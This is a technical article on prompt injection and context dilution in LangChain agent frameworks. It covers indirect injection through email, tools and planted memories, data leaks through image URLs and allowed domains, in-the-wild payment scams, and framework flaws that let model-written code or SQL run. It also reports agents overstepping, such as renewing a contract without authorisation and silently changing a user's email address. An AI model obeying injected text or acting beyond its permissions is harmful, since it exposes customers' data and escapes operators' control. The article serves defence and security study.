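# Prompt Injection and Context Dilution in LLM Agent Frameworks such as LangChain

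## How an agent framework builds what the model reads

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an inbox, search a database or send a message by itself. Developers therefore connect it to software that gives it a list of tools, runs the ones it calls and returns the results, repeating this loop until the task is complete. A model working in such a loop is an agent, and the software around it is an agent framework. LangChain, which Harrison Chase released as an open-source library in October 2022, is one of the best known.

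A model's context is all the text it reads before its next step, and two security problems start there. In prompt injection, text from outside carries instructions that the model follows although the agent's operator never authorised them. In context dilution, the operator's own instructions lose influence as other text accumulates around them, or drop out of the context altogether. Prompt injection usually involves an attacker, but context dilution can happen without one.

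The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition, for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It would not have made the list if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injections. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried yet.

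### The agent loop

The reference page for LangChain's *create_agent*, the function that builds an agent, gives the order of events. With the model provider's part filled in, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The framework gathers the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history of the conversation so far.
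2. The provider's software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, the units of text a model processes, each often a short word or part of a word.
3. The model continues the sequence. It produces either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and the arguments to run it with.
4. If there is a tool call, the framework runs the tool and appends whatever comes back to the list of messages. This new entry is a tool result.
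5. The framework calls the model again on the longer list. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

The model keeps no memory between calls. It reads the whole list each time, so a web page or email added at the second step can still influence the twentieth. The list keeps growing, but the context window, the most text the model can read at once, has a fixed size. LangChain allows runs of up to 9,999 steps by default and advises a lower limit for production.

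LangChain adds the system message to the front of the message list every time it calls the model, so the saved history does not need to contain it. An instruction that the user typed an hour ago reaches the model only if it is still in that history.

`create_agent` is built on LangGraph, a companion library that represents a program as a graph. According to LangChain's *Agents* page, the graph's nodes are steps and its edges connect them. One node calls the model, another runs the tools, and the agent moves back and forth between them. The agent's state, which includes the message history, passes through the graph. If the developer supplies a checkpointer, LangGraph saves that state under an identifier for the conversation, so the agent can later resume where it stopped. But an email that the agent read on Monday is then back in the context when the same conversation resumes on Tuesday, along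 with any instructions hidden in it. A separate store can hold data across many conversations and users.

Developers can also add middleware, code that the framework runs before, after or around each model call or tool call. In earlier versions, they changed the loop through a growing set of parameters, many of which depended on one another and worked badly together. LangChain gave this as the reason for introducing middleware in version 1.0, released in October 2025. LangChain's *Custom middleware* guide describes two styles of hook. Node-style hooks run in sequence at set points and suit logging, validation and changes to the state. Wrap-style hooks enclose a call and can change or skip it.

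Middleware is useful for security because it is ordinary code. A wrap-style hook can block a tool call whatever the model has read, whereas a rule in the system message works only if the model follows it. Some middleware, however, calls a language model itself and can therefore make a model's mistakes. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* catalogue lists 22 pieces that work with any model provider, and several of them do this, including one that summarises old messages and one that decides which tool calls are too risky to run.

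### An assistant that answers customer email

Suppose a company builds an agent for its support desk with three tools: `read_email`, `find_customer` and `send_reply`. The developer's system message contains two rules. The assistant may send replies only to the address on the customer's record, and it may never disclose one customer's details to another. An employee asks it to answer the newest message in the inbox. The model first calls `read_email`, then uses the sender's address to call `find_customer`. After those two steps, and before it drafts a reply, its context looks roughly like this:

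| | Part of the context | Who wrote the text | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message | Developer | The two rules and a description of the job |
| 2 | Tool descriptions | Developer | Names, purposes and arguments of the three tools |
| 3 | User message | Employee | The request to answer the newest email |
| 4 | Model message | Model | A call to `read_email` |
| 5 | Tool result | Whoever sent the email | Subject line and full text |
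| 6 | Model message | Model | A call to `find_customer` |
| 7 | Tool result | Company database | Name, address, past orders, staff notes |

The third column matters most because anyone who knows the support address can write row 5, and the model will read it in the same pass as the developer's rules. The database row may also contain text that a customer once typed into a form. The model may next call `send_reply`, with a customer's private record a few lines earlier in the same input.

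### What a message role does

Every message in the list has a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. In LangChain's code, each role is a separate kind of object. When the provider's software flattens the list into tokens, the role becomes a marker around a stretch of text, in the same stream as the text itself. Model makers train their models to give these markers weight, so that a system message takes priority over a user message and a tool result is treated as information, not as instructions. But no component checks that the model has kept to this order. An operating system can stop a program from writing to a protected file, whatever the program contains, while nothing comparable stops the text in row 5 from overriding row 1.

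*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses models' internal activity to test how well they learn the markers. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including the model's private reasoning, and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the activity inside the model. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only from the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The classifiers gave the passages of reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the markers in place, and 83% with every marker removed. The model's internal representation of the role hardly depended on the markers, because the style of the text was enough to produce it, and when style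 and marker disagreed, style dominated. Other models showed the same pattern. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

Training on roles and attacks still gives models some resistance. In a separate test of 100 attacks, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance mainly to models recognising attacks that resemble those in their training, and they point out that human testers routinely break models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. If their explanation is right, defenders can infer little about unfamiliar attacks from a low failure rate on familiar ones.

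### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, the engineer Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a piece of text, followed a command inside the text instead, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", which predates most agents, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He had noticed that people were building products on GPT-3 by combining their own instructions and a stranger's input in a single string, and he considered this a security flaw.

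In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker. This is direct prompt injection, in which the user supplies instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, such as row 5 of the table. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) that the attacker is then a third party and the user is often the victim.

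Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms (Willison, 2024). Willison defines a jailbreak as an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. The support desk employee who coaxes the assistant into writing something its maker trained it to refuse is jailbreaking it, while a customer's email that causes it to send another customer's address to a stranger is an indirect injection. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may inject a jailbreak, and NIST classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack. The distinction matters in practice because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still follow an injected instruction to send an email, which is a normal task for the assistant.

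Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and made the first systematic study of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built test applications with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts in an address book and storing notes, then placed instructions in the content those tools returned. The injected text could steer the model, and in most cases it kept doing so for the rest of the session, as one would expect when a loop feeds the same history back in at every step. In one demonstration, an email assistant similar to the one above forwarded the malicious message to people in the user's address book, where other assistants might read it.

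In this study, the team used LangChain for the applications that ran on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and connected GPT-4 directly through OpenAI's own chat format. Injections also worked on the GPT-4 applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, so the weakness cannot have been a bug in LangChain. The study is a limited guide to risk because the tools in its test applications returned prepared content and touched no real systems, and because it showed that attacks can work without measuring how often they succeed. Injections against the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot became much less effective when they were placed inside a larger program.

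### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in web software. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A vulnerable program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command. If the visitor types valid SQL, the database runs it.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value to look up, so if a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a user with that text as their name. This separation doesn't depend on detecting bad input, so it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

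In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader told him that an OpenAI model already accepted separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to do with the current architecture of language models.

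In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned security professionals against treating prompt injection as analogous to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, including any that mark text as data. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. NIST had called the two flaws similar a few months earlier. Both sources trace the problem to instructions and data sharing a channel, but David C objects to the inference that a known flaw must have a known fix.

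David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The support assistant fits this description well because it can read every customer's record, while the person emailing it can read none. David C's argument rests on how present models work and does not rule out a different design. But for anyone securing an agent today, it changes the aim from making injection impossible to making it less likely and less harmful. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

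### Context dilution

Text that an attacker gets into row 5 competes with the rules in row 1. Those rules can also weaken without an attack. By the sixtieth email of the day, the assistant's context is mostly old correspondence, and an instruction may have stopped working for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

*The instruction is present but weakly followed.* The rule about addresses is still at the front of the context, word for word, but the model sends a reply to a different address anyway. A long context can make a model less likely to follow an instruction, even when every token fits in the window.

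*The instruction was left out of a summary.* Frameworks make room in the context by compaction, which means summarising or deleting older parts. As the history nears a token limit, LangChain's summarisation middleware keeps recent messages and has a model summarise the rest. Suppose the employee asked at nine o'clock to see every reply about a refund before it was sent. The summary may record that the employee is working through the support inbox but omit this request. LangChain supplies the system message again at each model call, so summarisation doesn't remove it, but it can remove instructions given in conversation.

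*The instruction has been cut off.* Here the framework deletes text without replacing it. LangChain offers context-editing middleware that trims the conversation or clears old tool results. For example, row 7 of a tool result might contain a staff note saying that the account holder's brother must no longer receive information about the account. Once the framework clears that result, the model can't know about the restriction unless it looks the record up again.

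In all three cases, the model appears to ignore its instructions. A developer can tell them apart by reading the exact input to the model call that went wrong, which a tracing tool such as LangChain's LangSmith can record. If the full instruction is there, the model failed to follow it, and better storage will not help. If the instruction is missing, more emphatic wording would not have kept it in the input.

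## Tracing where untrusted text enters and what it can cause

Any stranger can write row 5 of the email assistant's context, and `send_reply` sends text out of the company. The path between them is a security risk, and most agents have several such paths. The first task in securing an agent is to find them all by listing every source of text that an outsider could influence and working out the most harmful action each could lead to. This exercise is central to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents. OpenAI adds the step of finding the boundary on each path that would limit the damage if the model followed instructions in the text.

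### Where outside text enters

User messages are the most obvious source of untrusted text. Only employees write them at the support desk, while a public chatbot takes them from anyone. Even an employee's message can contain a stranger's words, such as a letter pasted in to be summarized. Other software can also forge a user's request. According to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), the firm Manifold Security showed in July 2026 that another browser extension could forge the click that starts a built-in task in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and so make Claude read the user's Gmail.

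Retrieved documents, web pages and other tool results bring in text written by third parties. How far to trust this text depends on who could have written it, whichever system returned it. An internal customer database, for example, may contain text that customers typed. A shared folder is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who can save a file there. Web pages can also contain text that the agent reads but a human visitor never sees.

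Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. The model reads them on every pass through the loop, even if it never calls the tools. If the developer of the support assistant installs a third-party tool, part of row 2 comes from an outsider.

Long-term memory holds text from earlier sessions, and there may be no record of who wrote it by the time the agent reads it back. The origin of text can also be lost when it passes through another agent. For example, an agent that summarises web pages for a second agent may reword an instruction from one of those pages and pass it on.

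McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, ranks injections by how far they can spread. An injection confined to one session disappears when the session ends, but one that reaches memory returns in every session that loads that memory. Injections can also pass between agents through messages or a shared store, and the store may carry them into systems the defender doesn't control.

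### A malicious tool among useful ones

Developers often install tools in bundles. LangChain's documentation recommended importing whole toolkits, such as a set of five tools for Gmail, so that an agent could pick whichever it needed. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested what one malicious tool in such a pool could do to the others. The malicious tool was described as helping with a legitimate tool's work, such as preparing its input or checking its output. The model then called the malicious tool just before or after the legitimate one.

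The researchers collected 166 tools for LangChain and 115 for Llama-Index, another agent framework. They could run 66 of them without paid accounts or elaborate setup. For each of these, an automated system built a malicious companion, tried it on five tasks that called for the legitimate tool, and rewrote the companion's description if the first version did poorly. An attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of the five rounds.

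| What the malicious tool achieved | LangChain (37 tools) | Llama-Index (29 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran it alongside the legitimate tool | 27 | 23 |
| It obtained data from the legitimate tool's task | 27 | 21 |
| It corrupted the legitimate tool's input or result | 22 | 23 |

Many attacks far exceeded the low bar of one success in five. When the malicious tool was meant to run first, the median success rate for getting the agent to run it was 100% in both frameworks, counting only tools where the attack worked at all. Attempts to corrupt results succeeded less reliably.

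Li and colleagues call these tools vulnerable, although the weakness seems to lie mainly in how a model chooses tools. Their experiment began with the malicious tool already installed, so the figures are evidence of how much harm such a tool can do, but not of how often developers install one. The researchers think developers could easily do so, because volunteers contribute many of the tools and some repositories publish them without review. Even a careful review can go out of date, since some tools load their descriptions from a server while the agent is running. OpenAI recommends blocking any new action that a tool gains in an update until the person responsible for it has reviewed the change.

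### Instructions planted in memory

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Its agents keep their conversation history in a database shared across users and platforms. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked such an agent by asking it for money in a reply on the social network X, and it transferred a small amount of real cryptocurrency. Marking outside text as data was enough to stop this attack. The researchers then used the chat platform Discord to plant a false history, which the agent saved with the rest of the conversation. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent test currency to the attacker's address.

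To compare the two routes, the team built a benchmark with 166 tasks and 685 injections, covering transfers, trading and votes in online organisations. Agents built on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the 135 multi-step tasks. The team placed the same core malicious text once in the data each agent retrieved and once in a block of remembered history. The version in the data was worded more persuasively, using the user's name and the model's name, but memory injection still succeeded more often against every model. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, prompt injection almost never worked, while memory injection worked 55.1% of the time.

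Patlan and colleagues suggest that a planted memory resembles a request the agent has already accepted, while an injection in a web page reads like an order. If so, that would also explain why the best of the three prompt injection detectors they tried missed about half of the planted memories. Further training on examples of the attack cut its success rate against a smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7%, but the team tested this only on 31 single-step tasks.

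The benchmark inserted the malicious text directly into the memory block, so the 55.1% success rate applies only once an attacker has got text stored and the agent has retrieved it. The overall risk also depends on how often both happen. The models are old, and the rate for current ones could be very different. But the gap between the two routes is a good reason to test memory separately, since a model that resists injections in web pages may still follow those in its own history. The researchers recommend checking where a memory came from and whether anyone has altered it before the agent acts on it.

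### How much harm an agent can do

OpenAI offers three terms for describing what untrusted text can cause. An agent's reachable surface is all the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send information to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after accounting for working security controls. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before an independent decision is needed.

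The support assistant can reach the inbox, every customer's record and any address that `send_reply` accepts. The developer's two rules don't limit the damage an injection can do while they exist only in the system message, where nothing enforces them. At present, the worst the assistant can do is email one customer's details to somebody else. If an employee had to approve each reply, the worst it could do without approval would be to draft that email.

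OpenAI discusses a very similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and finds that approval solves only part of the problem. The agent has still read the sensitive records, and the data may leave by another permitted route. A defender therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

These terms apply even when there is no attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The supplier and amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. An agent could cause the same harm because an instruction had less influence in a long context or was left out of a summary. The blast radius is the same in either case, so one map can cover both prompt injection and context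 dilution.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a quicker test than estimating a blast radius. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The last condition is easy to miss because an agent can send information out in the web address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user to click.

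The test is useful because it applies to combinations of tools. Two tools that are harmless separately may together meet all three conditions, and sometimes a single tool does. GitHub's official connector for agents, for example, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes. Willison advises removing one of the three conditions and considers external communication the easiest to restrict. OpenAI restricted it in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits outgoing network requests. An injection can still distort the answer a user sees, but it has fewer ways to send out the user's data.

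The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An agent that deletes files or pays a fraudster may leak nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
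- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could accept messages only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A support desk has to read strangers' emails and look up records, so only the last option lets it do its job.

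Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. Meta's team accepted the criticism and revised the diagram. The rule is best read as a minimum, because Meta excludes agents' own mistakes and less serious results of injection, such as false information in a reply. An agent can comply with the rule and still send a refund email that an employee had asked to see first.

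The ElizaOS experiments suggest another gap, because Meta treats a session as new when it starts with a fresh context window. If an agent saves a stranger's text to memory in one session, a later session that loads that memory also has untrusted input, even if it never opens an email.

Better models could make such tests less necessary. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation by Trajectory Labs of its coding tool, Claude Code, running in a mode that decides which actions may proceed without asking the user. The evaluators used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of their 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that the mode could stop an attack in which one malicious third-party package contains instructions for the agent to run another. The result is impressive, but it covers one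 product and one set of scenarios, so the owner of a support assistant can't use it to predict how a different agent would handle a hostile email.

### Leaks that researchers demonstrated

Willison keeps a log of cases in which researchers got commercial products to leak data. In several, the product already restricted where data could go, but the researchers found a destination it wrongly treated as safe.

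In September 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that attackers could exploit through a public sales enquiry form. When someone at a company that used Agentforce asked the agent about an enquiry, instructions in the form could make the agent put the email addresses of sales contacts into the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list of approved domains and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted sites.

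Anthropic's Claude had a tighter restriction. Its web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a hostile website could use this exception to extract the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past conversations. Anthropic removed the exception.

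Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although these messages went to nobody else, an injected agent could include external images in them, and opening a message would leak links for downloading the user's files, according to a May 2026 report. Willison's entry records no fix. In a similar case from January 2026, Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own file service, and PromptArmor's researchers got the agent to upload files to an attacker's account there.

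### Attacks found in the wild

Criminals are also trying prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the public web. In one, a page posing as documentation for a software library told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a fake version of the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained hidden text telling agents that it was the authoritative site.

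Zscaler tried both sites on its own test agent with 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted copy of the real site to compare it with. The campaigns were real, but Mascellino gives no count of agents outside the laboratory that fell for either site. The payment scam can succeed without taking any private data, so the lethal trifecta does not cover it.

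Nobody has a good estimate of how common successful attacks are. In May 2026, McKerchar described the threat as still mostly theoretical, meaning that the best-known examples were demonstrations. He knew of no large, widely understood disaster at a company. He cites a Google study of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, which found injections ranging from pranks to attempts at data theft. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure covers hostile text on web pages and doesn't show how many agents read or followed it. It also leaves out private channels such as email, where an attack on the support assistant would arrive.

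In October 2026, thieves who had already compromised an engineer's computer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used an internal AI tool to help take control of two more developers' systems, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). The theft is the largest recent one to involve a company's AI tool, but it is not known to be a case of prompt injection. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considered the tool the only novelty and said that none of the other steps needed a model. The case is still relevant to blast radius, because anyone who steals access to an agent can reach whatever the agent can.

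### The map for the email assistant

The table below applies this to the support assistant. The first five sources are already in place, and the last four would appear only if the company extended the assistant.

| Source | Who can write to it | Reachable tool | Worst effect | Limiting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Employees, and anyone whose text they paste in | All three | A customer's details go to the wrong person | Code sets the recipient |
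| Incoming email | Anyone | `find_customer`, `send_reply` | One customer's details go to another | Code limits lookups to the sender's own record |
| Customer record | Customers, through forms; staff | `send_reply` | Private staff notes go to the customer | The lookup leaves out notes and unneeded fields |
| Tool descriptions | Developer; suppliers of any added tools | All three, plus the added tool | Emails and records go to a supplier's server | Reviewed, fixed versions; a block on unknown destinations |
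| Saved conversation | Anyone whose email the agent has read | All three | An old email alters a reply to someone else | A new conversation for each email |
| Help articles (if added) | Anyone with editing rights | `send_reply` | Customers receive false advice or a harmful link | Restricted editing; approved links only |
| Web pages (if added) | Anyone | `find_customer`, web tool | Customer data leaves in a web request | No web access in sessions that hold customer data |
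| Long-term memory (if added) | Anyone who influenced an earlier session | All three | Replies to many customers change | Separate memory for each customer; a log of every write |
| Another agent's output (if added) | Anyone whose text that agent read | All three | A hidden instruction spreads between agents | Fixed fields in place of free text |

The incoming email needs two controls. The developer's first rule, which limits replies to the address on a customer's record, would not be enough even if code enforced it, because an attacker can also be a customer. That attacker's email could tell the agent to look up someone else and include that person's details in the reply, which would go to an approved address. The second control is code that lets the agent open only the sender's own record, so the attacker gets nothing new. An attacker who forges another customer's address doesn't gain much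 either, because the reply goes to the real customer.

Both controls are in code outside the model, close to the action they limit, as OpenAI advises. They don't restrict what a reply says, so an email could still cause the assistant to promise a refund the company doesn't owe. They also depend on the framework's own code handling the model's output safely.

The map needs revising whenever the agent gains a tool, a data source or a permission. A web tool, for example, would add a row to the table and give every existing source another way to send data out, including the incoming emails whose replies the company had restricted.

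## Patching places where framework code trusts model output

An agent framework has to act on what the model writes. If the model names a tool and supplies an email address, the framework can check both before acting. But some framework code has run the model's text as a program, sent it to a database as a query, or used it to rebuild saved objects. An injected instruction then becomes a conventional software exploit, because the attacker can get the model to write something harmful that ordinary code carries out.

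These flaws are easier to fix than prompt injection because a developer can correct the code even if the model remains just as easy to fool. The class takes its name from *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), whose dataset of 116 cases also includes other flaws in the software around models.

A publicly reported flaw often has a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue, and a CVSS score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not whether a particular application uses the affected function. Even a flaw scored 9.8 may therefore be irrelevant to a given project.

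### Running code that the model wrote

Early versions of LangChain had components for questions that a short program answers better than a language model does. PALChain, for example, asked the model to write Python code for a problem and then ran it. Other components did the same for spreadsheets and data tables. None of these components checked the code first, so anyone who could send the application a question could try to make its server run code of their choice, which is known as remote code execution.

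Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for such flaws with a tool they named LLMSmith. It traces function calls through a framework's source code, from the functions that developers use to the dangerous ones that run text as code. The team found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, and all but one allowed code execution. Three CVE numbers, each scored 9.8, cover the five LangChain functions on the list:

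- CVE-2023-36095 is the flaw in PALChain.
- CVE-2023-39659 covers three functions that build agents for working with data tables.
- CVE-2023-34541 is in `load_prompt`, which ran text from a saved prompt file as Python. Other researchers had found it first, and it requires a malicious file, not a malicious question.

The team then attacked 51 public applications that seemed likely to run model-written code. They succeeded against 17, gaining lasting control of the server in 14 cases and full administrator rights in four. Applications with public source code were compromised far more often (14 of 24) than those without (3 of 27). Because the team picked likely victims, the overall rate of one in three is a poor guide to applications in general. The 34 failures are also weak evidence of security, since 13 of those applications were malfunctioning and 10 couldn't run code at all. Only two protected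 code execution, by running the code in the visitor's browser.

Filtering the code was a weak fix. The developers of PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data tables, had restricted which keywords and functions the model's code could use, but the researchers got around those restrictions and a fix in LlamaIndex. LLMSmith found no exploitable flaw in Auto-GPT, an early agent that ran each piece of code in a separate container, although other researchers had already escaped the container. Isolation also needs maintenance, but developers don't have to foresee every harmful program.

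Context dilution sometimes weakened the attacks. PandasAI placed each question inside a long template, and the surrounding text often made short malicious requests ineffective. The researchers could overcome this, so a long template does not replace isolation.

### Querying a database with SQL that the model wrote

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listing site with LangChain 0.0.189 to study chatbots that answer questions from a database. The model turned a visitor's question into an SQL query, LangChain ran the query, and the model wrote an answer from the results. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

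With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot deleted a table or listed every user's details simply because a visitor asked it to. Even after rules were added to the prompt forbidding changes to the database and access to other users' data, attacks with GPT-3.5 broke both rules in all 30 attempts. Instructions planted in a job listing also took effect when somebody else asked about jobs. In one case the agent changed a user's email address and then answered the original question without mentioning the planted listing.

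Five of the seven models the team tested were reliable enough to run an agent that makes several queries, and all five broke the rules in the prompt. Only GPT-4 resisted the planted instruction to change an address; PaLM 2 and Llama 2 made the change but exposed the attack in their answer or got stuck in a loop. The other two, Guanaco and Tulu, could run only the simpler chatbot that makes one query, and they were vulnerable wherever the team could test them. All of these models are now old, and current ones may refuse far more often, but the model's refusal would still be the only safeguard if the database account had unlimited rights.

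Parameterised queries do not help here because the model writes the whole command, not just a value within it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know SQL, since the model will translate a plain-language request. The support assistant's `find_customer` tool can avoid the problem if it accepts only an email address and puts it into a fixed, parameterised query.

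For applications that need model-written SQL, Pedro and colleagues built four defences and tested them on a bookshop application, using the same seven attacks.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, out of seven | Added time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | 4 | Negligible | The chatbot can still read other users' records |
| Code that rewrites each query to cover only the user's own rows | 2 | 1.87 ms | The developer must set a condition for each sensitive table |
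| Loading the user's data into the prompt beforehand | 2 | 0.7 ms | The data takes up space in the context |
| A second model that inspects query results | 2 | About 0.4 s | An injection may fool this model as well |

Together, the defences stopped all seven attacks. A read-only account and query rewriting, which don't depend on a model's judgement, were enough to stop six. Only the second model caught the seventh, in which planted text made the chatbot give a false answer. The researchers tested the defences only against attacks they had written themselves. This matters most for the second model, because a differently worded attack might get past it, whereas the database rejects any write from a read-only account however the request is worded.

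### Rebuilding objects from saved data

Programs often serialise data, which means converting an object in memory into text or bytes to store or send it. Deserialisation rebuilds the object. Deserialising data from outsiders is dangerous because creating an object can itself run code.

LangChain labels its own serialised objects with a reserved key. Until December 2025, its saving functions did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key. When an application loaded that data, LangChain could treat an outsider's text as one of its own objects and rebuild it. This flaw, CVE-2025-68664, could reveal API keys and other secrets in the server's environment. An attacker could also use it to create objects that make network calls or handle files, but only objects from LangChain's own trusted packages, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

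GitLab notes in its advisory on the same flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version that an attacker can use prompt injection to control extra fields in a model's response. If the application saves that response and loads it later, the model's output reaches the vulnerable function. Cyata, the security company that reported the Python flaw, stressed that it was in `langchain-core`, the package at the centre of the framework, rather than an optional add-on.

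OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3, the highest of any recent flaw in LangChain. LangChain fixed the bug and also made its loading functions stricter. By default, they now accept only a limited set of core objects, no longer take secrets from the environment, and block Jinja2 templates. These changes could break existing applications, so developers may be tempted to restore the old settings.

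In May 2026 LangChain disclosed CVE-2026-44843, in which older parts of its own code still let the loading function accept any object that LangChain could serialise. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) attributes the flaw to overly broad lists of allowed objects. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-44843 Detail* makes clear that the flaw did not allow an attacker to create arbitrary Python objects. An audit still has to check each call, because a safer default has no effect on code that overrides it.

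### Loading files from a path in a prompt configuration

LangChain can store a prompt as a configuration that refers to other files, such as a template. Before March 2026, the functions that load these configurations would open any path listed in them. NVD's *CVE-2026-34070 Detail* warns that if an application accepts configurations influenced by users, someone could name a file outside the intended folder and have the application read it. Checks on file extensions limited this to text, JSON and YAML files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026), but developers often keep passwords and settings in such files.

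According to DepScope's list of flaws in the package, LangChain now rejects such paths unless a developer sets `allow_dangerous_paths=True`, and it has deprecated the old functions. One of them is `load_prompt`, which ran text from prompt files as Python in 2023. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain package* reports a similar path flaw affecting `load_chain` in versions up to 0.1.10. Model output can reach this kind of flaw only if the application lets a model write configurations or choose paths, as one that generates its own prompts might.

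The path flaw requires an application that accepts outside configurations, and a separate flaw in LangGraph requires a particular storage component and an exposed search function. The Hacker News (2026) therefore overstated the risk when it presented these two flaws and CVE-2025-68664 as ways to take sensitive data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment".

### Reloading an agent's saved state

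LangGraph's checkpointer saves state that can include text from outsiders, and researchers have reported several flaws in the code that finds and loads this state.

In November 2025, LangGraph's developers fixed CVE-2025-64439, a flaw in the default serialiser. According to *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the serialiser switched to a different format if its usual one failed, and loading data in that format could run code. TuxCare's *CVE-2025-64439* gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.4, which is not directly comparable with scores under the older version 3.

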